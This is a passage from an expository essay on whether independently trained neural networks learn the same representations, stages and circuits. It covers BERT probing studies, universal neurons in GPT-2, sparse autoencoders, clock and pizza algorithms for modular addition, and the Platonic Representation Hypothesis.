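An example with eight pictures of shapes illustrates both the strength and the limits of this argument. There is one picture for each combination of large or small, red or blue, and round or square. Here a representation is a grouping of the pictures, and two pictures are in the same group if the network gives them identical vectors, so that later layers cannot tell them apart. There are 4,140 possible groupings. A grouping works for a label, such as size, if no group contains pictures with different values of that label.

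| What the network must report | Groupings that work | Share of all groupings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,140 | 100% |
| Size | 225 | 5.4% |
| Size and colour | 16 | 0.4% |
| Size, colour and shape | 1 | 0.02% |

For size alone, the network can group the four large pictures in any of 15 ways and the four small ones in any of 15 ways, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 groupings. For size and colour, there are four pairs of pictures, and the network can merge or separate each pair, which gives 2⁴ = 16 groupings.

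Three simple labels thus eliminate all but one of the 4,140 candidate groupings. This supports the multitask argument only in part, because the labels determine which information the representation must keep but not the format. The remaining grouping keeps every picture separate, which the raw pixels already do, so a network that merely copied its input from layer to layer would also pass.

A layer could represent the eight pictures in many formats. It could use three neurons, one per property, each with a value of 0 or 1. Pictures that differ in one property would then be 1 apart, and pictures that differ in all three would be 1.73 apart. It could use eight neurons, one per picture, which would put every pair 1.41 apart. Or it could use a single neuron that takes the values 0 to 7, with distances from 1 to 7. These representations contain the same information, but they would differ on any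 measure based on distances.

Networks might also agree because training favours the smallest number of groups that will do the task. In the example, a network that has to report only size would then form two groups, large and small. That leaves only one possible grouping for the easy task, as there was for the hardest one. If separately trained networks agree on an easy task, the reason could therefore be a shared preference for simple solutions rather than the difficulty of the task.

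### Why some steps must come first

Format matters because a single layer can compute only some functions of its inputs. Suppose a neuron responds if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t. Its inputs are a horizontal-edge detector and a vertical-edge detector, and it should respond when an image has exactly one of the two kinds of edge. No choice of weights and threshold achieves this. The neuron must not respond to a blank image, so t must be at least 0. It must respond to either edge alone, so both weights must exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the neuron also responds when both edges are present.

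The network therefore needs an intermediate layer, which has to come first. In general, if one computation depends on the result of another and no single layer can do both, their order is fixed. Language seems full of such dependencies. Knowing which phrases name people, for instance, makes it easier to work out whom "she" refers to.

Architecture can also impose an order. The first layers of a convolutional image network process only small patches of the image, so they can't recognise a large object. Two such networks may move from small features to large ones because engineers built them that way, rather than because the task required it.

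Even where the task does require an intermediate step, it may not determine which one. Here are two ways to detect exactly one edge, each with two neurons in the middle layer:

| Image | "Any edge" and "both edges" | "Horizontal only" and "vertical only" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Horizontal edge | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Vertical edge | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
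| Both edges | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The "any edge" network subtracts its second middle neuron from its first, and the "horizontal only" network adds its two. Both always give the right answer, with the same number of layers and neurons. But the "any edge" network's middle layer responds identically to a horizontal edge and a vertical one, while the "horizontal only" network's middle layer responds identically to a blank image and one with both edges. Each middle layer loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no map of any kind can turn either one into the other.

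### BERT and the classical pipeline

The best-known evidence for ordered stages in a trained network comes from BERT. Older text-processing programs often worked as a pipeline that labelled each word's part of speech, parsed the sentence's grammar, picked out names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and then decided which phrases referred to the same thing (coreference). BERT was trained to do none of these tasks, only to fill in missing words and to predict whether one sentence followed another.

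In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes for eight labelling tasks to look for the old pipeline's steps in BERT. They froze BERT's weights so that training a probe couldn't change BERT's representations. Each probe received only the vectors for the words in question, such as a pronoun and a name, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

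They didn't simply test one layer at a time, because the information for a task might be spread over several layers, and BERT might discard some of it higher up. Instead they used two measures of where a task is solved. For the first, the probe reads a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights as it trains. If sₗ is the weight on layer l, and the weights add up to 1, the task's centre of gravity is

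Σ l · sₗ.

For the other measure, they trained a series of probes. The first could read only layer 0, which represents words without their context, and each later probe could read one more layer. The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of the improvement. If a probe scored 60% with layer 0 alone, then 80%, 84% and 90% as layers 1, 2 and 3 became available, the expected layer would be

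(1 × 20 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 6) / 30 ≈ 1.5.

By both measures, part-of-speech information came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. Tasks about grammar tended to depend on a few layers, while tasks about meaning used most of the network. The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

This result is striking because nobody had taught the network any grammar. But the two measures place the stages in different layers. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the measures differ because the probes could guess many easy cases from shallow statistics in the early layers, while hard cases took many more layers.

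The average layer is therefore an unreliable guide to the order of computation. Suppose a network solves 90% of the examples for one task in layer 1 and the rest in layer 20, and solves every example for another task in layer 3. The expected layers are 2.9 and 3, so the first task appears to finish slightly earlier, although its hard cases take 17 layers longer. Name recognition in BERT looked rather like this, with many examples solved in layer 1 and a long tail solved in later layers. Part-of-speech tagging is also an odd first stage, because 89% of the tags were already right at layer 0, and the expected layer excludes those tags.

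Individual sentences often didn't follow the average order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the team) only after the semantic role had become clear. In another sentence, they first labelled the second word of "China Today" as a date, then as part of the name of a television network. In both cases, a decision from a supposedly earlier stage changed after one from a later stage, which couldn't happen in a strict pipeline.

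Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined this evidence in 2022 and argued that it didn't conclusively support a pipeline-like separation of layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) applied similar probes to a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and found that the information for a single task was spread over different parts of the network. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that related models hold linguistic knowledge at different depths. The learned weights also don't reliably measure how much each layer contributes, because a layer whose vectors are twice as long needs only half the weight to contribute as much. And a probe's success doesn't show that BERT uses the information.

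BERT tends to make simple grammatical information available before information that depends on more of the sentence, but the claim that it works through the engineers' stages one after another is much harder to defend.

### Stages in larger language models

Most large language models since BERT predict the next token from the ones before it. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposed that they share four stages. In "detokenization", the model combines fragments of text into meaningful units. In "feature engineering", it builds features that depend on context. Probes become much more accurate during this stage, but the model makes little progress towards choosing the next token. "Prediction ensembling" then turns the features into plausible next tokens, and "residual sharpening" removes leftover features that add noise to the prediction.

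If this account is right, it supports the idea that the task shapes the stages, but not the idea that networks relearn the classical pipeline. The final two stages produce the next token, and the old programs had no equivalent because they were built for a different task. We may therefore learn little about the later layers of a model that writes text from BERT's resemblance to those programs.

Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2025 comparison by Wolfram and Schein of several dozen open-weight language models. Layers at the same relative depth in different models tended to arrange their inputs in similar ways, with the progression stretched or squeezed to fit the number of layers. Tenney and colleagues had seen the same stretching between the two sizes of BERT.

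The stretching is evidence against the simplest explanation of stages. If a stage needed a fixed amount of work, and each layer did as much as it could, a deeper network would finish that stage at the same layer and have layers left over. The very deep image classifier that Kornblith and colleagues probed fit this prediction, because its accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through its layers. But in the language models, the stages spread out over the available layers. Dependencies between steps can explain why one stage comes before another, but not why a stage takes up a similar fraction of a shallow network and a deep one. That probably depends more on how training distributes work among layers.

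### Other solutions to the same task

Recurrent networks can test more directly whether a task has only one workable solution, because they are small enough to train many times and analyse closely. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, used three tasks common in neuroscience. In one, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to keep a running total of the signal the cue selects.

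They first trained 40 networks on this task in the ordinary way, with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 found essentially the same solution. Each network stored the total as a position along a line of states, with a separate line for each cue. Without new input, its activity would stay nearly still at any point on the line. Someone who saw only these networks might reasonably conclude that the task required such lines.

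Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with an extra penalty that rose if a linear map could reconstruct the first network's activity from the new network's activity. They exempted the part of the activity that directly produces the output, since any two successful networks must share that. The new network still learned the task, but with oscillating activity instead of lines of stable states. It also kept a less consistent linear record of the signal it was supposed to ignore. Across the three tasks, the alternative networks sometimes did better than ordinary ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions, so they weren't just worse solutions.

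The task evidently allowed several solutions, but ordinary training kept producing the same one. Similarly, in the picture example, a preference for few groups left one solution to an easy task. A defender of contravariance can fairly reply that, under the principle, easy tasks like these should have many solutions, which is why Yamins and Nayebi advise neuroscientists to study complex, natural tasks. But the defender then concedes that the agreement among the 40 ordinary networks came from training rather than from the task. Applying the same penalty to a network that learns ImageNet or next-token prediction would better test the principle.

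Ordinary training doesn't always lead to one solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a wide range of solutions to each of several tasks, and these solutions fell into a handful of types. Its networks also varied considerably in quantitative measures on the running-total task, even though Qian and Pehlevan found one qualitative solution there. Networks can share a general mechanism and still behave differently outside the training conditions. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same objective produced rhythms through several different internal structures. A fairly independent group of neurons for the slow theta rhythm largely persisted from run to run. The task here seems to constrain some parts of the solution rather than dictate all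 of it.

### Shortcuts and overlapping stages

The idea that difficult tasks force particular stages also assumes there is no easier way to succeed. Huh and colleagues accept that a system with one narrow purpose may rely on shortcuts, or on effective representations that have little to do with reality. They limit their argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, where a given shortcut is more likely to fail.

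However, different networks can learn the same shortcut. If most photographs of cows include grass, two classifiers may both learn to detect grass, and their representations will agree closely because of a regularity in the data, not because both networks follow the steps an engineer would have chosen. High agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that they divide the task into the "right" steps.

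Stages can also overlap. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can read, so several analyses can proceed at once, and a later layer can return to an unfinished one. BERT's results on two of the tasks about meaning fit this well. One task was classifying the relation between two phrases, and the other was identifying finer properties of semantic roles, such as whether a participant acted deliberately. On both, the learned weights were close to uniform, and the probes kept solving new examples across nearly all the layers.

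*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* tested the order more directly by deleting layers and swapping neighbouring ones. These changes harmed performance much less in the middle of the models than near the beginning or end. If each middle layer had needed the finished result of the layer just before it, swapping the two should have severely harmed performance. Each broad phase of processing seems to depend on earlier phases, with considerable freedom in the order of the steps within a phase.

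## The claim that networks learn the same features and circuits

Two networks can go through the same broad phases of processing while using quite different features and circuits. The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn the same features and circuits. If it is true, a curve detector found in one image model should have a counterpart in other image models.

### From convergent learning to universality

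In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li and colleagues found that separately trained image networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces, but not the same individual directions within them. The two edge-detecting networks that differ by a 45-degree rotation are a simple case, since their neurons span the same plane but no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a research programme in *Zoom In* (2020). They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that the same features and circuits form across models. They found curve detectors in the early layers of many image models, and detectors for places where fine texture meets coarse texture. The circuits behind these detectors were also similar across models.

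Whether networks learn the same circuits matters in practice to people who study how trained networks compute their outputs, because taking a circuit apart by hand is slow. If circuits recur, the work carries over to other models, and researchers could eventually compile what Olah and colleagues called a periodic table of circuits. If every model is different, it makes more sense to build automated tools and skip the details, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a theorist's version of the argument, that behaviour many systems share should depend mainly on what they have in common and so should have a simpler explanation than any single model does.

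How much of what researchers learn about one network carries over to others depends on which version of the hypothesis is true. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish a strong form from a weak one. Strong universality claims that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality claims that models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily, so that each network in effect uses its own selection from a common repertoire. Under the weak form, researchers could learn the repertoire once, but they would still have to check which items a new network uses.

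Gurnee and colleagues also separate several levels at which networks might agree:

| Level | What the networks share |
|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs |
| Algorithmic | The same computational steps |
| Representational | The same information in their representations |
| Implementation | Individual components that do the same job |

Agreement between networks at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another. For example, two networks that sort lists perfectly compute the same function, but they may use different sorting algorithms.

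### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues tested the implementation level under favourable conditions. Their five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens of text.

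With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. To correct for this, they repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other copies, which replaces each neuron with an arbitrary mixture of the neurons in its layer. They then subtracted the average correlation of these matches from the original average. A neuron whose best matches averaged 0.8, against 0.2 after rotation, would have an excess correlation of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but admitted that no principled threshold exists.

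In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and about 4% for the small GPT-2. Strong universality therefore fails badly for individual neurons, even between models that differ only in random seed.

The few neurons that passed are inactive on most text and occasionally respond very strongly, while the activations of the other neurons look roughly like a bell curve. Most of the neurons that passed have a clear interpretation. One responds almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, another responds in medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to produce a number between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a close match in one copy usually had one in all the others, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences.

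Dravid and colleagues (2023) found that vision models share some units, which they called Rosetta neurons, even when the models were trained for different purposes. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored individual dimensions of representations by how well they recurred across 162 trained models. Random noise scored 0.030 on average, and dimensions from untrained networks scored 0.047. The untrained networks shared some structure with each other, but it was very different from what trained networks learn. Architecture and image statistics alone therefore don't produce the shared dimensions, which must come mostly from training.

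### Features that recur, and tools that don't

The low count for GPT-2 doesn't rule out shared features, because a feature can be a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a representation from a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero for any given input. Each number in the list is a candidate feature. The method does to a network's activations roughly what Olshausen and Field's sparse code did to photographs.

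In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, Lan and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on several language models. They paired features whose activations correlated and found that the paired features were arranged in significantly similar ways across models. This supports the hypothesis, although choosing pairs by correlation makes agreement more likely.

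In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations from one language model, varying only the random seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to break up a representation, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

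This makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds share 30% of their features, and autoencoders trained on two different models share 25%. The 25% overlap is close to the most this method could have found, even though it looks like poor agreement. To separate differences between the models from instability in the autoencoder, a study needs the overlap between seeds on one model as a reference.

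### Adding numbers on a circle

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check these results against, so several groups have studied small networks on mathematical tasks, where researchers can write down the possible solutions and compare them with what the network does.

The standard example is modular addition, which works like a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113 and concluded that they used the following method, where p is the modulus:

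1. Represent each number a as an angle, 2πka/p, by storing its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. Add the angles of a and b, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

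One frequency is enough in principle, but the right answer then scores only slightly higher than its closest competitors. With p = 59 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.99. At k = 17 those neighbours score −0.24, so if the network adds the scores for both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and its neighbours get 0.76. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used between three and eight frequencies.

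Chughtai and colleagues generalised this method from shifts around a circle to other groups of operations, such as the reorderings of five items. In that group, combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Their algorithm represents each element a by a matrix ρ(a), and multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to adding angles.

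Most groups have several such families of matrices. The basic ones are the group's irreducible representations, which Storan and colleagues also used for chords. (These are unrelated to representations in the sense of a layer's activations.) For modular addition, each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation. A network can succeed with different selections of them, which makes the task a good test of the strong and weak forms of the claim.

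Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and reported that every network used the algorithm they had proposed. They also trained 50 networks on reorderings of five items. Most learned two irreducible representations, but which ones they learned and how many varied between seeds, even though the data and architecture were identical. Some representations were much more popular than others, and one was never learned. Simplicity only partly explained these preferences, because the networks favoured one four-dimensional representation over another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

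### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, challenged even the weak form by describing what seemed to be a different algorithm for modular addition. The angle-adding method, which they called the "clock", has to multiply cosines and sines. A transformer can do this through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. They therefore trained some networks to add modulo 59 with attention held constant, so that it couldn't help with multiplication.

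These networks appeared to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies near the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies near the rim at 195 degrees, which doubles to 390 degrees, again 1 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this method the "pizza".

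The network can double the angle without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t and absolute values are easy to compute with ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. But the method works poorly when the two inputs are nearly opposite. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both lie at the centre of the clock, although the sums are 8 and 10. The pizza's scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. Extra frequencies help, because inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

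Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart:

| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to each input (1 = identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance (0 = correct-answer score depends only on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

After the researchers isolated one circle, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the first network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. As they gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

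The two algorithms also don't describe every network. Zhong and colleagues classified the embeddings as circular in only 34% of the successful one-layer networks, and in 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test was strict, and a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction could fail it while still using waves, so the other two thirds of the one-layer networks didn't necessarily use an unknown algorithm. But most of the debate about the clock and pizza algorithms concerns the minority of networks that passed the test.

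### Reordering without matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment on reorderings of five and six items, with the same architecture, but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the networks check simple facts about the result, such as whether the item in place 5 ends up in place 1, rather than multiplying matrices.

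One neuron can check whether two reorderings, applied in turn, move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the item from place 5 to some place m, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron for m from 1 to 5. The second fills place 1 with the item from some place m′, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for m′ from 1 to 5. The contributions cancel exactly when m and m′ are equal, which is when the item from place 5 ends up in place 1. Five items and five places give 25 such facts, which together identify each of the 120 reorderings.

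A subgroup is a smaller collection of a group's elements that is itself a group, such as the reorderings that leave the item in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. For example, all the reorderings that move the item in place 5 to place 1 form a coset. Across 228 networks, more than 99% of neurons met Stander and colleagues' criterion for tracking the cosets of some subgroup.

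Stander and colleagues then tested the account by altering the networks. If a neuron works by cancellation, reversing the sign of both contributions should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. A neuron that checks for cancellation also only needs to distinguish zero from everything else, and ReLU hinders this by discarding negative totals. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the trained networks, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The cancellation account predicted this improvement, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

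Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts. They found that the networks' output scores correlated with the scores the matrix algorithm predicts, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can produce the same correlation. Chughtai and colleagues also reported recovering the matrices almost perfectly from the networks' activations, while Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. The interventions make the coset account more convincing, but they don't explain this discrepancy.

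If the coset account is correct, networks trained on reorderings still have a common repertoire, but it consists of subgroups instead of matrices. The two accounts can also differ on which circuits are the same, because some subgroups can show up as different irreducible representations in different runs. These are two circuits under the matrix account but one under the coset account.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

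Cosets didn't at first seem to help with modular addition because the moduli in the best-known experiments, 59 and 113, are prime, so their groups have only trivial subgroups. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by loosening the definition of a coset.

They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, and the number is in their intersection.

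A neuron whose response follows a wave can do something similar without exact cosets. With modulus 59, a wave of frequency 17 that peaks at 0 is almost as high at 7 and 52, and only slightly lower at 14 and 45. A neuron following that wave responds to all five numbers, although they have no common remainder. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the number that scores well on all of them. On this view, clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm.

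McCracken and colleagues' theorem implies that if a network's frequencies are random, then with modulus 59, five are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by at least a tenth of its own score. With modulus 5,900, nine are enough. In experiments, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves generally left accuracy intact. With modulus 66, where exact cosets exist, networks learned the frequencies that produce them more often than other frequencies.

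Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues disputed the difference between clocks and pizzas more directly in a follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and looked at the inputs to the neurons just after attention. In a true clock, these inputs should represent the summed angle as a point on a circle. In both networks, they instead formed nearly the same filled disc, which is what averaging produces. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds were again almost indistinguishable in this layer. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

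This is good evidence that Zhong and colleagues misdescribed the layer after attention in their clock network. But the networks still differ in how their outputs respond to each input, and their similar discs don't by themselves explain why. The same people led both 2025 papers, so the evidence for a single algorithm doesn't yet come from two independent groups.

A fourth design differs more from the others. When a network without attention receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which records each input's angle separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as universality too, because a linear map turns the torus into the disc by adding the two points. But no map can recover the torus from the disc, because the torus distinguishes 3 + 10 from 10 + 3 and the disc doesn't. The two are therefore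 different representations by the usual standard, which requires an invertible linear map.

### Can universality always be rescued?

A sceptic could fairly complain that researchers defend the hypothesis by weakening it. When the matrices varied between networks, researchers said that the family of matrices was universal. When the clock and pizza algorithms seemed to differ, others found an algorithm abstract enough to include both. If researchers keep doing this, every network that adds correctly will count as "computing the sum", and universality will be true of all successful networks by definition.

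Part of the complaint is justified. McCracken and colleagues prove that neurons following waves respond to approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that the theorem holds for any wave. The coset description therefore adds nothing once we know that a neuron follows a wave. Likewise, if every neuron in a group combines one wave in a with one wave in b, all at the same frequency, their joint activity must be the torus or a linear image of it. The substantive finding in both cases is that the neurons follow simple waves.

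Mathematics can also guarantee that a description fits every network. Any list of 59 numbers is a sum of waves, and any list of 120 numbers, one for each reordering of five items, is a sum of pieces belonging to the group's irreducible representations. Finding that a network "uses waves" or "uses irreducible representations" would therefore mean very little. Chughtai and colleagues' result is informative because the network they studied most closely used only 17 of the 120 available directions.

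A related danger is choosing the description after seeing the network. An earlier study of modular multiplication found that networks used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. But multiplication becomes addition if we relabel each number by its logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 2 has logarithm 2 and 6 has logarithm 3. These logarithms add to 5, which is the logarithm of 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 is divided by 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this relabelling to apply the methods for analysing addition to a transformer that multiplies. An analyst who can try every possible relabelling could probably find a pattern in almost anything, but this one follows from the task and can be chosen before looking at the network.

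An abstract claim can still rule things out. The claim that networks need only a logarithmic number of frequencies does, and some networks violate it. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns about half as many frequencies as the modulus (29 for modulus 59) instead of a handful. McCracken and colleagues therefore limit their claim to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer, and say they don't know why the change occurs. A proof about training could establish such limits before anyone runs the experiments. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) works towards this with a theory of how networks learn group operations. It treats modular addition as the same kind of problem as detecting exactly one of two edges, which is addition modulo 2.

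Experiments could also count against the matrix account of reorderings. If it was correct, particular products should appear in the hidden layer, and Stander and colleagues could look for them. They also tested their own account with interventions that would have counted against it if the results had been different.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets for all groups. They have studied only groups of modular addition, which have very little internal structure, and rely on Stander and colleagues for permutation groups, which have a great deal. Groups in between would be a proper test. Networks that solved the task with neurons that ignored approximate cosets would refute the conjecture. Researchers would have to define approximate cosets for those groups before the test, because if they could widen the definition afterwards to fit any result, the conjecture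 would predict nothing.

Claims that larger models share circuits would be clearer if they specified which aspect of a circuit should be universal. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two code models across two languages and found that both had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but the models processed those concepts at different depths and the circuits built up differently over the layers. Two models are too few to tell whether architecture, training data or chance caused the differences. If the finding generalises, a third code model should have circuits for the same concepts, possibly at other depths. To test this fairly, researchers would need to list the concepts in advance, set a threshold for a match, and check that disabling each circuit in the new model impairs the behaviour they expect.

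## The claim that models converge on one representation of the world

Huh and colleagues make a claim about whole representations rather than individual features or circuits. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". It is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for reality. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows, and propose that models are recovering better and better representations of the world that casts them.

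This claim goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks have roughly the same representations. Huh and colleagues add that the shared representation models how probable different events in the world are. One could accept that networks agree but reject this addition, because they might agree for reasons that have little to do with reality. The experiments mostly concern the agreement, and a mathematical argument is meant to connect it with the world.

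### Vision models, and captions paired with pictures

The finding that more capable vision models agree more came from an uneven collection of 78 models: 60 convolutional networks, 17 vision transformers and one untrained network. The convolutional networks were trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes those of unrelated inputs apart. Nearly all of them had their own set of training images, many of them artificial. Huh and colleagues tested each model with linear probes on 19 tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached 80% of the best score. The weak models probably included many trained on artificial images, which could make them differ from each other regardless of their competence.

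The more striking test compared vision models with language models trained only on text. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k set to 10. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. A language model's score with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well it predicted text. CLIP, trained on pictures and captions together, had the highest scores with the language models, and further training on ImageNet labels lowered them.

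The highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated representations would share about 0.1 of a neighbour, a score of 0.01, although choosing the best pair of layers raises that figure somewhat. The agreement is therefore well above chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences still to explain. The upward trend could also level off far below 1.

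Neighbour overlap is also a lenient test. When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, they found only a very weak trend. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) object that the hypothesis is that models agree fully, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest criteria for agreement. They also note that after null calibration, the correction that Gröger and colleagues applied, neighbour overlap still grows with model size, while the growth in CKA largely disappears.

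### Why larger models might agree more

Besides the argument from many tasks, Huh and colleagues give two reasons to expect convergence as models grow. The first, the capacity hypothesis, assumes that one representation is best for a given objective. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks with different designs will learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute more functions, so two large networks are more likely to both be able to compute the best representation.

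Fitting a curve is a simple example. Suppose one learner approximates a sine wave with flat steps and another with a polynomial. If they can use only a few steps or terms, their best approximations will look quite different. With hundreds, both will come very close to the wave, and so to each other.

But the two learners agree on the curve, which is their output. The capacity hypothesis explains agreement inside networks only if the objective favours one intermediate representation as well as one set of outputs. Different objectives must also have similar best solutions, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, and training must find those solutions.

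Larger networks have more ways to compute the same outputs, which could make them less likely to converge. Huh and colleagues address this problem with the simplicity-bias hypothesis. Some training methods explicitly penalise complicated solutions, for example by keeping weights small, and deep networks seem to be biased towards simple functions even without such penalties. If this bias grows with size, two large networks could be more likely than two small ones to reach the same solution, even though more solutions are available to them.

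The 40 recurrent networks that all learned the same solution, when others were possible, are good evidence that training favors simple solutions, but they don't show that this preference grows with network size. A solution that is simple for one architecture may also not be simple for another, so two networks that both prefer simple solutions could prefer different ones. For example, treating every part of an image alike is easy for a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere, but a transformer has to learn much of this from data.

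Simplicity is also supposed to link the shared representation to reality, on the grounds that the fundamental laws of nature may be simple. This is the weakest step in the argument, because even if they are, the simplest good description of what people photograph and write about probably isn't a list of those laws.

### An idealised world in which convergence follows

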